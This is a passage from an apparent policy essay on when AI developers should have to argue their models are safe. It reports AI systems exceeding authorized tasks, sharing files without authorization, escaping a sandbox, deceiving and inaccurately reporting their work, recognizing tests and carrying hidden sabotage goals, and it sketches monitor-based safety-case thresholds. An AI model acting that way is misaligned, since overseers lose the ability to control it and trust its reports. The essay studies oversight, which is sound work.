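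Disclosure can have its own trigger. On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misaligned behavior, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. In one case, agents working together shared files without authorization. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) explains that employees can flag a case, which safety teams then investigate and decide whether to publish. The breach of Hugging Face would have gone to a track for large investigations. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often such behavior occurs, so they can reveal new kinds of failure but aren't enough to estimate the propensity term in a risk estimate.

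### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month because of how the model behaved in internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

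A capability threshold could not have distinguished the model OpenAI released from the one it withheld. The released model, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, and the new model was even better at complex tasks. OpenAI withheld the new model because of a difference in propensity, which it found without waiting for an incident.

| Trigger | Breach of Hugging Face | GPT-6.1 Astra |
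|---|---|---|
| Ability threshold for cyber skills | Applied from February, but the duty left gaps | No help in telling it from the released model |
| Ability combined with reliance and access | Probably not, if assessed for the evaluation alone | Depends on where people would have used it |
| End of the argument that the model is too weak | By February | Before the release decision |
| Observed behavior | About 30 minutes after the escape, in the replay | In tests before release |
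| Incident | After the harm | Not before release |

The decision is encouraging evidence for behavioral triggers, but the trigger wasn't a written number. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting on its work. Outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would apply the same bar to a model it needed more.

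Developers will face pressure to move the limit. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. Every day, customers will notice models giving up too early, but they will only occasionally notice one overstepping its authority. Fixing the limit before training would make it harder to accept more overstepping in exchange for less laziness.

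### A duty to argue safety without a trigger

Since all these triggers can fail to activate when they should, a regulator could require developers to argue that their systems are safe at all times. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation for frontier training runs is close to such a requirement. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors.

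The July breach is the best argument for such a duty. OpenAI had underestimated its model, and an underestimate means fewer safeguards under a capability trigger. With a standing duty, staff would have had to explain in writing why the evaluation was safe and what would happen if the sandbox failed. A reviewer might have asked why no monitor was running. The duty would have made this gap more likely to be caught, but not certain, because the reviewer might also have underestimated the model.

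A safety case also covers access and reliance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* ties a safety case to a given context, so the argument no longer applies if staff give the same model new permissions. A capability threshold would not detect this change. OpenAI's guidelines don't cover access and reliance because they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

Critics can reply that an argument, unlike a test score with a cut-off, has no clear point of failure, so the author of a weak argument can always add to it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Its sabotage reports describe the risk as very low but don't give a level at which the company would have to stop. The developer also usually judges its own argument.

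This objection is right about safety cases as companies now write them, but developers could fix much of it by stating in advance which observations would end the argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already promises to record foreseeable conditions under which the justification for accepting a risk may cease to hold. A published list for an internal research agent might look like this invented one:

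| Claim in the safety case | Observation that ends it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox contains the model | One escape, in testing or in use |
| Monitors catch at least 95% of serious violations | They miss more than 20 of 200 planted ones |
| Tests reflect ordinary behavior | The model recognizes more than 5% of them |
| People review every change to training code | An agent gains permission to skip review |

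If any of these happened, work would stop until the developer had repaired the argument and someone else had accepted it. The limits can allow for chance. For example, monitors that catch 95% of violations would miss more than 20 of 200 in only about one in a thousand tests. The standing duty would then have its own triggers, which would cover access and monitoring as well as capability. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. This would also keep a developer from quietly rewriting the list of triggers.

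The claim that a model has no hidden dangerous goals is the hardest to treat this way. For the reasons given above, good behavior is only weak evidence for it. The clearest evidence against it would be the sabotage itself. A safety case that would fail if this claim were wrong should not be enough to let a developer proceed.
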